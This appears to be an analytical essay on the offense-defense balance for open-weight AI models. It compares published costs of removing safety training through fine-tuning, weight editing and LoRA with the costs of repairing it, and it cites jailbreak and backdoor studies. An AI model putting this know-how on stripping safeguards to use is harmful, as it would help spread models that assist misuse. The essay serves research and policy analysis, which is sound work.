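In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, but held back its larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released them in stages. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker time to fix it before publishing it. The critics said that malicious people would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed access to it to prepare.

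Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether those arguments hold for AI. Jervis had compared forces, but they compared the uses of a piece of knowledge, asking whether publishing it helps people who want to cause harm more than people who want to prevent it. They set aside the other benefits of open science, so their answer alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

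For attackers, the effect depends first on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers. (Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse publication because another group will soon publish the same thing.) It also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. They have to notice and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or further knowledge to act on it. Sometimes they can also use defensive knowledge against defenders, for example by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

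Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." The range depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific idea may help experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while a model's weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model.

The same two factors apply to defenders. A warning is worth little, for instance, if everyone already knows about the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors that concern defenders only:

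- How many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem?
- Does an effective solution exist? A superficial weakness is easier to remove than one built into the foundations of a system. It also matters whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether the attack is so powerful that it would overwhelm any defense.
- How hard is it to spread the solution? The owner of a website can change its code once for every visitor, but nobody can replace the world's locks from one place.

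Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. The flaws are fairly easy to find, so keeping them secret often does little good. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Publishing a flaw therefore often helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare the patch.

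Nuclear engineering is close to the opposite. The design of a uranium centrifuge is very useful for making a bomb but useless for building a better shelter. Physical locks have a similar problem. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

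Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be hard to fix because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. This exploits people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which a software patch can't fix. Software might detect the fake voice, but using it would require monitoring telephone calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

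Attackers can also adapt to detectors. The researchers who built Grover, a model that generates fake news for study, found that articles that had passed its detector were harder to catch afterward, unless the detector trained on many of the new examples.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Most of their argument is about protecting society from a model that works as its user intends, and they say much less about protecting the model's own safeguards.

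### Applying the factors to open models

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) applied the same factors to models with published weights. Few attackers could have made such a model themselves, but publishing the weights lets others run it without paying to train it. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the chips needed to run it rented for about $4 an hour.

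Access to weights also helps attackers get around safeguards, sometimes on other models. Seger and colleagues describe research that used two open-weight models to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Defenders benefit from having more people look for faults, but finding a fault in a model is often easier than fixing it. Developers may not know what inside the model causes the problem, and their fixes tend to be incomplete. Users also have less reason to install a safety update than a software patch. A patch usually protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update often removes an ability that some users will want to keep.

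Seger and colleagues concluded that publishing models favors attackers more than publishing software does. They called this tentative because the balance varies with the model, its use and the parts that the developer releases. Publishing models could still help defenders on the whole, since the conclusion only compares models with software. Seger and colleagues didn't calculate a ratio of attack costs to defense costs, so their conclusion depends on how they weighed the factors.

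Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, moved further from Jervis by treating society as a whole as the defender. They list six things that influence whether an AI system mostly threatens or protects it:

- what the system can do
- who can use it
- how easily people can modify it
- how it spreads
- what safeguards it has
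- the political and legal conditions around it

Fine-tuning belongs under the third element. Corsi and colleagues note that it can also help defenders, who can quickly adapt a model to detect new threats. They expect the same system to favor offense in some fields and defense in others. Their list helps organize evidence, but they leave measuring the six elements to future research. Until someone measures them, the framework can't predict whether attackers or defenders will win a particular contest.

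### Whether a single balance exists

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyberspace favors offense and nine that it favors defense. Attackers need only one success, for example, but they may have to get through several layers of defense to achieve it. Lohn didn't try to add the arguments up, and thinks defining a single balance is "probably not feasible or even desirable."

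One reason is that people use the term for different outcomes. They may mean how likely attacks are, how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how far a country can intimidate its rivals. Some mean how inconvenient it is to stay safe, as when an office worker has to remember thirty passwords. These measures don't always agree. Cyberattacks have cost their victims a lot of money, but their military effects have been more modest. Even the cost of attacking is unclear. Lohn and colleagues had earlier found estimates for offensive operations that differed by a factor of a million. Lohn prefers to ask how AI will shift the balance from where it is now.

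Garfinkel and Dafoe had already offered a partial answer by defining a balance for a stated objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. They suggest speaking of "an" offense-defense balance instead of "the" balance. Slayton likewise limits hers to specific operations between specific adversaries. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber operations, also holds that the advantage varies by tool and can be measured. Estimates that differ by a factor of a million are less surprising if they cover very different operations, and a narrower definition should reduce the difference.

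This makes the measurement workable but limits what it shows. Someone could measure precisely how much it costs to make one model stop refusing requests and still not know whether that helps anyone carry out an attack. Lohn's doubt still applies to any attempt to combine such measurements into an overall judgment of open-weight models.

### Tests for open-weight models

A fair measurement has to start with a goal for each side. The attacker's goal might be a model that answers most of the harmful requests it used to refuse and is still about as capable as before. Without the capability requirement, an attack that ruined the model would count as a success. The defender should likewise have to restore the refusals while keeping the model useful for ordinary work.

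Both sides' costs should include skilled labor and failed attempts as well as computing. Labor made up most of the cost of Stuxnet, and Slayton notes that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts. A fine-tuning run that costs a few dollars may have taken weeks to design, although other teams don't have to repeat that work if the first team shares the result.

Researchers should also vary the resources available to attackers and defenders. One experiment gives only one row of a table like Garfinkel and Dafoe's, and a defense that multiplies the resources an attacker needs by ten at one level of effort may add almost nothing at another. They should also measure how much a model with its refusals removed adds to what attackers could already get elsewhere, because removing a refusal matters little if the answer is easy to find.

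Lowering the cost of realignment would be the most revealing test of the theory. If the ratio of costs determines the outcome, attackers should then have fewer working models stripped of their safeguards. Shevlane and Dafoe's last factor, the difficulty of spreading a solution, suggests instead that attackers would keep their stripped copies even if realignment cost nothing.

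## What it costs to remove safety training

Two teams reported in 2023 what it cost them to remove a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed the safety behavior of a commercial model with ten examples and a few dollars at most. But that model was closed, and they used a paid fine-tuning service that its seller could have restricted or shut down.

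*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes attacks on open-weight models, whose developers have no such option. Meta had invested heavily in Llama 2-Chat's safety training, using human feedback and extensive adversarial testing. With one chip and less than $200, Lermen and colleagues got the 70-billion-weight version to refuse only about 1 percent of harmful requests on two tests. The model kept its abilities on two tests of general performance. The same method worked on two smaller versions and on Mistral's Mixtral.

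Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported much lower costs for attacks on the next generation of Meta's models. Removing safety training from a model with 70 billion weights took 45 minutes on one chip and cost less than $2.50. A model with 8 billion weights took five minutes and less than 50 cents, or half an hour on a free online service. The drop from $200 to $2.50 could have been smaller than eightyfold, because both figures are upper limits and the $200 may have covered all four of the models that Lermen and colleagues attacked. The trend is clearer in chip time, which, according to *Badllama 3*, fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

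Someone who will pay $2.50 to remove a model's safety training would probably also pay $25, so another tenfold drop in price wouldn't bring in many new attackers. The resulting model's capabilities matter more than the price, and they depend largely on which model the attacker starts with.

### Larger models have more to uncover

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger safety training was holding back in models of different sizes. They work at FAR.AI, the nonprofit that found the universal jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini. For each model they estimated:

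effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that the model gets right. The questions are harmless, but they cover knowledge close to what someone would need to build a weapon or attack a network. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability of the model with its safety training removed minus that of the original.

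The team tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the models' safety training in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 examples and by editing the weights directly.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests about biology, though the 70-billion-parameter version complied with many more. Versions with the safety training removed complied with as many as 95 percent. Accuracy hardly changed, so the safety training had left the models' knowledge in place.

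The gap widened with size in both families. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest. If an attack raised compliance from 4 to 95 percent in both models, the gap would be 0.55 × 0.91, or 0.50, for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.91, or 0.77, for the largest. The difference would come entirely from the largest model's higher accuracy.

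This calculation probably understates the difference. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would get about a quarter of them right. Correcting for guessing reduces the two accuracies to 40 and 80 percent, and the gaps become 0.36 and 0.73. A larger weakness of the measure, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model that does well on harmless multiple-choice questions may be worse at giving correct instructions for something dangerous.

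In Slayton's terms, the value of an attack rises with the size of the model. A developer who tested only the version intended for release would not have seen the risk growing, because the original models scored about the same at every size. The larger ones contained more knowledge but did not reveal more of it.

These models had ordinary safety training, with no hardening against attacks.

### The newest models

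Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and developers could have made safety training harder to remove since then. Evidence from 2026 suggests that at least some leading developers have not. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic report that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. One of the techniques was direct editing of the weights, often called abliteration.

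Wright (2026) reports in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that the original GLM-5.3 scored about 90 percent on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The version stripped of its safety training scored 3, 2 and 12 percent, with no significant loss of capability. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3, so it has a reason to draw attention to the model's faults, but anyone with enough hardware can download the model and repeat the tests.

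Large size doesn't seem to prevent this kind of attack either. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) reports experiments on removing refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

Nor does resistance to jailbreaks help, as CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, points out in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

Stripped models that ordinary users can download are also very compliant. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, grading nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were stripped versions that outsiders had made and published. One complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with 100 percent.

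The test covered only two models, and others stripped of safety training may comply less often. If the responses were spread evenly, each percentage is based on only about 90 responses, and the testers asked each question once, with no follow-up. A model that complies with a request may also give a wrong answer.

Across the pilot's sample, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research instead of stating a harmful purpose, with no change to the model's safety training. Attackers gain more from removing safety training when it works well, because someone who can get answers to 42 percent of requests by lying has less need to remove it than someone whose model refuses nearly everything.

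### Adding dangerous abilities costs much more

How much fine-tuning an attack needs depends on the attacker's goal, which Glaser and Kaufmann say an analyst must specify. Removing refusals gives an attacker access to what a model can already do. Teaching a model something dangerous that it can't yet do takes much more than 51 examples.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI easily removed refusals from gpt-oss-120b before the company released the model. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests.

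They then used OpenAI's best training methods to try to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They were simulating an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars.

A million dollars is 5,000 times the upper limit that Lermen and colleagues gave for the cost of removing refusals, and 400,000 times the limit in *Badllama 3*. If the cost of defense stayed fixed, the offense-defense balance would be higher by the same factors. But the million dollars is an assumption about what an attacker could spend, and nobody has established that a smaller budget would fail or that a larger one would succeed.

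The training considerably improved the model's results in biology. OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models, which it had judged below its "High" risk level. For biology, "High" means a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two were about equal on average. The altered model was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

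Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, so the cheap attack accounted for much of the expensive one's success. The original model scored zero on one of the tests because it refused to answer, so before-and-after scores are also a poor measure of new ability.

The expensive training barely improved the model's hacking. It did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference could have been chance. Without hints from the researchers, it solved none of the more realistic exercises, which required breaking into a simulated network. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals made no difference, and web searches rarely found anything useful. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues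 estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a victim's network probably couldn't.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level in either field. OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Wallace and colleagues list reasons a real attacker might do better. For example, their specialist data were limited, and they didn't restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

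The results are also for gpt-oss, a model from August 2025 that lacked the general ability needed for hacking. Each new open-weight model comes with more of that ability. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and no attacker had to pay for a seven-figure training program to make it capable of this. Once a developer has published a model with a dangerous ability, an attacker may need only to remove its refusals, so the cost of reaching the same goal can fall sharply within a year.

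### What the prices leave out

The prices for removing refusals mostly cover renting chips for one successful attempt. They leave out damage to the model, the hardware needed to run it afterward, and people's time.

An attack that removes a model's refusals can also damage the model. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, attacked a 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had made from its larger model R1. One attacked version scored over 93 percent on an automated measure of harmful answers, and its refusal rate fell to 1.7 percent. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it no longer reasoned before replying and that the answers had become much worse, so they chose a lower-scoring version whose answers were usually detailed.

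Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar problem. On harmless trivia questions, a grader usually rated their fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, although the loss was smaller in larger models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, so the damage would not have been visible from that test alone. Direct editing barely harmed the answers, so an attacker who can use it may lose little quality, at least on questions this simple.

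Failed attempts add to the cost. Murphy and colleagues tested more than 30 versions of their attacks across several models. An attacker who needed 30 attempts at $2.50 each would spend $75, which is still very little.

Hardware is a more serious obstacle for the largest models. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight Nvidia H100 chips, enough to remove safety training from models of up to about 300 billion weights with their standard software. They had to handle the 405-billion-weight Llama separately, using a compressed copy that they couldn't edit directly.

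An attacker needs hardware once to strip a model's safety training, and again every time the model runs. For a model with 2.8 trillion weights stored at one byte each, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, the model costs $105 an hour to run, or about $75,000 for a month of continuous use. Someone who wants answers to a few questions could afford an hour or two. For someone who wants the model to search for software flaws day and night, running it would cost far more than stripping it.

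Skill is harder to price than computing. *Badllama 3* used standard fine-tuning methods, which thousands of people know how to use but a beginner would have to learn. If an engineer spends 40 hours on the job at $100 an hour, the labor costs $4,000, or 1,600 times as much as $2.50 of chip time. Estimates that count only computing can therefore be too low by a factor of a thousand or more. Even so, $4,000 is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

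### One success can serve everyone

Tse and colleagues noted that once one team has stripped a model of its safety training, other people need only download the result. The change that *Badllama 3* describes fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, at least 1,400 times as much. Many people also share complete stripped models on the same sites that host the originals. Both stripped models that Tech Against Terrorism tested were available this way.

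A model stripped of its safety training can be copied and shared, whereas a state that pays for the forces to take one province can't copy them for other states. If 1,000 people download the model, the engineer's $4,000 of work comes to $4 each, and with 10,000 downloads it comes to 40 cents. The people who download it pay none of this and need no skill in fine-tuning. If somebody runs the model as an online service, its users don't need the hardware either.

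A defense that makes the first attack more expensive can delay or deter it, but it doesn't affect people who download the model a successful attack produces. The same would be true of a model with added dangerous abilities. OpenAI kept its altered versions of gpt-oss private, but a group that spent a million dollars on such a model could publish it for anyone to download for free.

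## What it costs to restore safety training

A company that downloads a model from a stranger can't be sure that the model still has its safety training, and may want to restore that training before customers use the model. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the safety training from models and then tried to restore it in the same models.

### Attack and repair on the same models

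Rui Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, GLM-4 and Google's Gemma 2, four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked each version of each model 1,900 harmful questions, and three other models voted on whether each answer was unsafe. People who checked 200 answers agreed with the vote 84 percent of the time. The unsafety score is the share of answers voted unsafe. Utility is the average score on four tests of factual knowledge, math, reading and everyday physical reasoning.

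At the start, Gemma 2 gave unsafe answers to 2 percent of the questions, GLM-4 to 25 percent, Llama 3.1 to 35 percent and Mistral to 53 percent.

The team compared six fine-tuning methods, each of which can remove or restore safety training, depending on which answers the examples favor. Four of them, including LoRA, train the model to imitate example answers. The fifth, direct preference optimization (DPO), gives the model two answers to each question and trains it to favor one. The sixth combines both approaches.

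DPO turned out to be the most useful for repair, and its formula shows how it differs from imitation. Let p be the model's current probability of giving an answer, and p₀ its probability before the repair began. Training then tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(safe) / p₀(safe)) − log(p(unsafe) / p₀(unsafe)) ] )

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. Before training starts, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the safe answer and halving that of the unsafe one reduces the loss to 0.22. The model only has to become more likely to give the safe answer relative to the unsafe one, without having to copy the safe answer word for word.

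The hybrid method was the most effective for attacks. It raised the four models' average unsafety score from 29 to 75 percent and lowered their utility by only about one point out of 75. LoRA needed the fewest examples. With just 13, one for each of 13 kinds of harmful request, it seriously weakened the safety of every model except Gemma 2, and its results leveled off at about 65 examples. Gemma 2 resisted all four imitation methods. LoRA raised its score only to 9 percent even with all 390 examples, while the hybrid method raised it to 80 percent.

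The team repaired Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with examples from two public datasets. One set had 950 examples covering 19 kinds of harm, and the other had 500 covering 10. The larger set worked better. DPO generally restored the most safety, except in models attacked with LoRA or a close variant. It also took much longer to run than the other methods and noticeably reduced Llama's utility. With the smaller set, most methods reduced Llama's unsafety score by no more than 20 points after the more effective imitation attacks. One LoRA repair cut Llama's utility from 78 to 56, apparently because the model got worse at following instructions.

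When an attack had failed to break Gemma 2, three of the six repair methods made the model less safe. A company that repairs every model it downloads as a precaution could therefore weaken one that didn't need repair.

Rui Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between attack and repair to the examples each uses. Attack examples pair harmful answers with refusals that sound much alike, so the model gets one clear signal about what to stop doing. In repair examples, the preferred answer only has to be less harmful than the other, so it might be a refusal, a warning or harmless advice. A model that imitates such varied answers tends to learn their wording but not what makes them safe, which is why training it to compare answers works better for repair.

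### Thirteen examples against 950

If each training example counts as one unit of cost, dividing the smallest effective attack by the larger repair set gives an offense-defense balance of:

13 / 950 = 0.014

By this count, the defender needs 73 times as much as the attacker. This ratio is a very weak guide to real costs, but if it matched them, offense would have an enormous advantage.

The main problem is that the team looked for the smallest attack that worked but not for the smallest repair. They tried attack sets of 13 to 390 examples. For the repair they used 950 examples, 50 for each kind of harm, because a defender doesn't know what the attacker's examples contained and has to cover as much as possible. Perhaps 95 would have worked as well.

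The 13 and the 950 also come from different parts of the study. The team repaired models that had undergone the full 390-example attack, which gives a ratio of 390 / 950, or 0.41. In another experiment, on Llama 3.1, the team repaired the model with the attacker's own 390 examples after swapping the preferred and rejected answers. This worked better than using either public dataset, and the ratio is 390 / 390, or 1. A real defender wouldn't usually have the attacker's examples, but could write similar ones.

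Examples also differ in how much labor and compute they require. The team had to check the harmful answers by hand, while the repair examples were already public and a refusal takes one sentence to write. On the other hand, DPO takes more compute per example than LoRA. Nobody can add up the labor and compute without converting them to money or at least to hours of work.

### Repair with a single example

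A different team, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, did look for the smallest repair. They fine-tuned models on 100 to 1,000 harmful examples and then trained them for ten passes on one harmful question paired with a refusal. These are the percentages of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse:

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair | After 1,000 harmful examples | After repair |
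|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 10.6 |

All three models ended up at least as safe as they were originally, though Mistral hadn't been very safe to begin with. Their scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. On an older 7-billion-weight Llama model, the repair took a little over a minute of chip time (about 0.02 hours). The procedure also converged within ten passes on Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights.

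Dividing 1,000 attack examples by one repair example gives a ratio of 1,000, more than 70,000 times the 0.014 calculated above, but an attacker doesn't need 1,000 examples. The smallest attack in one study used 13 examples and the smallest repair in the other used one, which gives a ratio of 13 and favors defense. The models and tests differ, so this ratio is rough, but it is fairer than 0.014 because both sides are making the best use of what they have, as Glaser and Kaufmann's definition requires.

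The team used an algorithm to pick the one example from 256 candidates, and the choice mattered. When the example was a general refusal, the older Llama model failed to refuse at most 0.3 percent of harmful requests, compared with up to 16.4 percent when the example refused one specific kind of request. But much the same example worked on every model they tried, so others don't have to repeat the search.

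Jiawen Zhang and colleagues also tried attacks that a simple repair might miss. In one, the attacker guessed the exact question the defender would use for the repair and trained the model to answer it harmfully. In another, the model behaved safely unless a request contained a secret phrase. The single example repaired Llama 3.1 completely in both cases, even though the repair didn't use the secret phrase. This matters to a company that uses a stranger's model, because the company can't know what the stranger did to it.

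A repair that consists only of refusing could make a model refuse too much. When the team exaggerated the correction, the model started rejecting ordinary requests. With the correction at normal strength, the model still did well on database queries, math, summaries and general conversation. But none of those tests used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, where excessive refusals would be most likely to appear.

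### Why so little training is enough

One example could hardly supply all the information a model needs to handle harmful requests, so that information must still be in the model after the attack. Jiawen Zhang and colleagues found that the changes a single refusal makes to the weights point in nearly the same direction as the average over all 256 candidates, and roughly opposite to the changes that harmful examples make. In the four models they examined, 20 directions accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the correction's strength, in matrices with thousands of possible directions.

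Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found direct evidence that the knowledge survives. They studied accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. Training a version of Llama 3.1 on only 100 ordinary examples raised its rate of harmful answers on their test from zero to 86 percent. Inside the model, the signal for refusing still built up from layer to layer, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the altered one restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing.

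The repairs were also small. Training on ten safety examples undid the damage from fine-tuning on 100 ordinary ones, and 50 undid the damage from 5,000. Without any training, starting the model's answer with words like "I'm sorry" reduced harmful answers from 86 to 35 percent in one version and from 60 to 2 percent in another. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models' responses to harmful content stay highly correlated before and after fine-tuning, even when their other behavior changes a lot.

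A deliberate attack may change the model more deeply. Rui Zhang and colleagues found that after the successful hybrid attack on Gemma 2, the model's later layers produced words related to the harmful request, where the original model's layers had produced apologies. They concluded that the attack had overwritten the refusal rather than suppressed it. But they examined only one question, and the single-example repairs worked on models trained on up to 1,000 harmful examples.

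These results also cast doubt on the idea that repair is harder because safety data carry a varied signal, since one refusal was enough for a model to relearn safety. The public datasets may have been a poor choice because they train a model to prefer the better of two answers, when restoring safety only requires examples of refusal. The experiment with the swapped examples, which were plain refusals, also supports this explanation.

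### Repairs without retraining

Many companies already quantize a model before using it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this step to restore safety. The method first finds a boundary, in each layer of the original model, between its internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. It then adjusts the quantization settings so that activity on harmful requests moves back to the correct side, while activity on harmless requests stays about the same. It needs 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, and nobody has to write safe answers to them.

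They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on data that was 5 percent harmful. The share of harmful answers fell from 40 to 8 percent, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 48.0 to 47.2 percent. With 10 percent harmful data, the share of harmful answers fell from 67 to 4 percent in Gemma 2 and from 60 to 6 percent in Qwen 2.5.

Repairing the Llama model took 1.4 hours on a professional graphics chip, compared with 14.5 hours for the fine-tuning that had damaged it. On an RTX 4090, a gaming card, the repair took about 40 minutes. It needed only 7 gigabytes of memory because it handles one layer at a time. The roughly tenfold difference between 1.4 and 14.5 hours doesn't measure the offense-defense balance either, because the 14.5 hours were spent teaching the model a new task. Someone who only wanted to remove its refusals would have needed far less time.

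Tan and colleagues also found that a repair can look successful because it has damaged the model too badly to give useful answers, including harmful ones. When they reduced both the weights and the activations to 4 bits, harmful answers fell to 3 percent, but accuracy fell to 28 percent and the text became less coherent.

Some repairs are even faster. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) collects many repair methods in one software library so that people can compare them under the same conditions. The quickest methods calculate how safety training changes a model's weights and add some of that change to the damaged copy. In one case study, fine-tuning a small Llama model on medical consultations reduced its refusals on a standard test from 87 to 57.5 percent. The best patches took three to four seconds and brought refusals back to 72 percent, recovering about half of the loss. But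 the patch has to be the right size, because at full strength one of the same methods reduced refusals to 13.5 percent and wrecked the model's medical knowledge.

Slower methods restored more of the safety training. After the team fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code, it refused only 14 percent of harmful requests, down from 78 percent. A patch raised the rate to 68 percent. Repeating the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects safety gave a rate of 89 percent, and training the finished model not to produce harmful content gave 99 percent, but both methods take hours. Refusal rates alone can mislead, because another method in the comparison left a model unable to solve any of its math problems.

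A company can also leave the weights unchanged and add protection while the model runs. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a small additional network that checks each request, triggers a refusal if it is harmful, and otherwise passes it to the fine-tuned model. This reduced the rate of harmful answers from 19–31 percent to below 1 percent, with little change in accuracy. But the company has to keep the extra network running, and anyone who copies only the model doesn't get its protection.

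### Five rounds of attack and repair

Rui Zhang and colleagues ran something like an arms race, attacking and repairing Llama 3.1 five times in a row with the hybrid method.

With the repair set of 950 examples, attacks and repairs both became slightly less effective with each round, so the scores after attacks and the scores after repairs moved closer together. This doesn't fit a runaway advantage for offense, in which attacks should have kept their full effect while repairs stopped working. The model also became somewhat less useful over the rounds.

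With the other repair set, the defender came closer to defeat. The first repair, which used 500 examples, reduced the unsafety score only from 74 to 63 percent. Later attacks and repairs had little effect, and the score settled at about 77 percent. The attacker used the same method and examples in both contests, so the defender's choice of data caused the difference in outcome.

Repairing the model with a swapped version of the attacker's own examples worked best, but even this did not return it to its earlier state. Each attack or repair adds changes on top of the previous ones, leaving traces of them all in the weights. This may be why both attacks and repairs gradually become less effective.

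The experiment can't test Jervis's prediction that an offensive advantage makes spending escalate, because each side used the same number of examples in every round. A better test would let each side add examples until it regained its previous result. If the defender needed 10 examples in the first round, 30 in the second and 90 in the third, that would be an arms race of the kind Jervis described. If the numbers stayed level or shrank, the contest would count as stable under the theory. The test should also use a good repair method, since a defender who chooses a poor one can lose even when the balance favors defense.

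Outsiders can't normally change a company's own copy of a model, so any later damage to its safety training is mostly accidental. The company may still fine-tune the model every few months and weaken that training each time. Seth and colleagues list the stability of repairs under repeated fine-tuning as an open question.

### The price of repairing one copy

The chip time can be converted to money at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for renting a chip. The single-example repair of a 7-billion-weight model then costs about 6 cents, and the repair by quantization about $4.20. *Badllama 3* gave an upper limit of 50 cents for stripping a model with 8 billion weights. Dividing the price of the attack by the price of each repair gives two very different balances:

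0.50 / 0.06 = 8.3

0.50 / 4.20 = 0.12

The first estimate favors defense and the second favors offense. The estimate of 8.3 is better, at least for a model of this size, because it uses the cheaper repair. It is still rough because the figures behind it come from different models and probably different chips, and the 50 cents is only an upper limit.

The difference between these prices hardly matters once labor is included. If the repair takes an engineer as long as the attack, both cost about the $4,000 estimated earlier and the balance is close to 1. The repair could take less time, because the engineer can use a published method and doesn't have to hide anything. It could also take more, because the engineer has to find out whether the model needs repair and check that the repair worked.

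That checking can be difficult. In a second case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model to assess loan applications. Its refusals on general safety tests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent, a drop that a company might well have accepted. But on requests designed to elicit unfair lending decisions, the share of answers that justified a decision by something like the applicant's sex or religion rose from 67 to 96 percent. A patch combined with adjustments while the model ran raised general refusals to 97.5 percent, higher than before the fine-tuning, but biased justifications fell only to 83 percent. So a lightweight repair can restore a model's refusals without fixing everything else that fine-tuning damaged.

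It is also unclear how well these figures apply to the largest models. Tan and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion weights, and the results for single-example repair on open-weight models go only up to 70 billion. But the hardware such models need is also an obstacle for attackers, and a company that runs one already has it.

Realigning one copy of a small or medium-sized model so that it refuses harmful requests again costs at most a few dollars in computing with the better methods, and often only cents. The premise that attacks are cheap and realignment is costly is therefore wrong for a copy whose holder wants it repaired.

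## Whether a repair can reach copies already downloaded

Glaser and Kaufmann judge a war by its final outcome, so an attacker who takes a province and then loses it to a counterattack has failed. To counterattack by realigning a model that a misuser has stripped of its safeguards, the defender would have to change a file on that person's computer, even though realignment itself takes little compute and can work very well.

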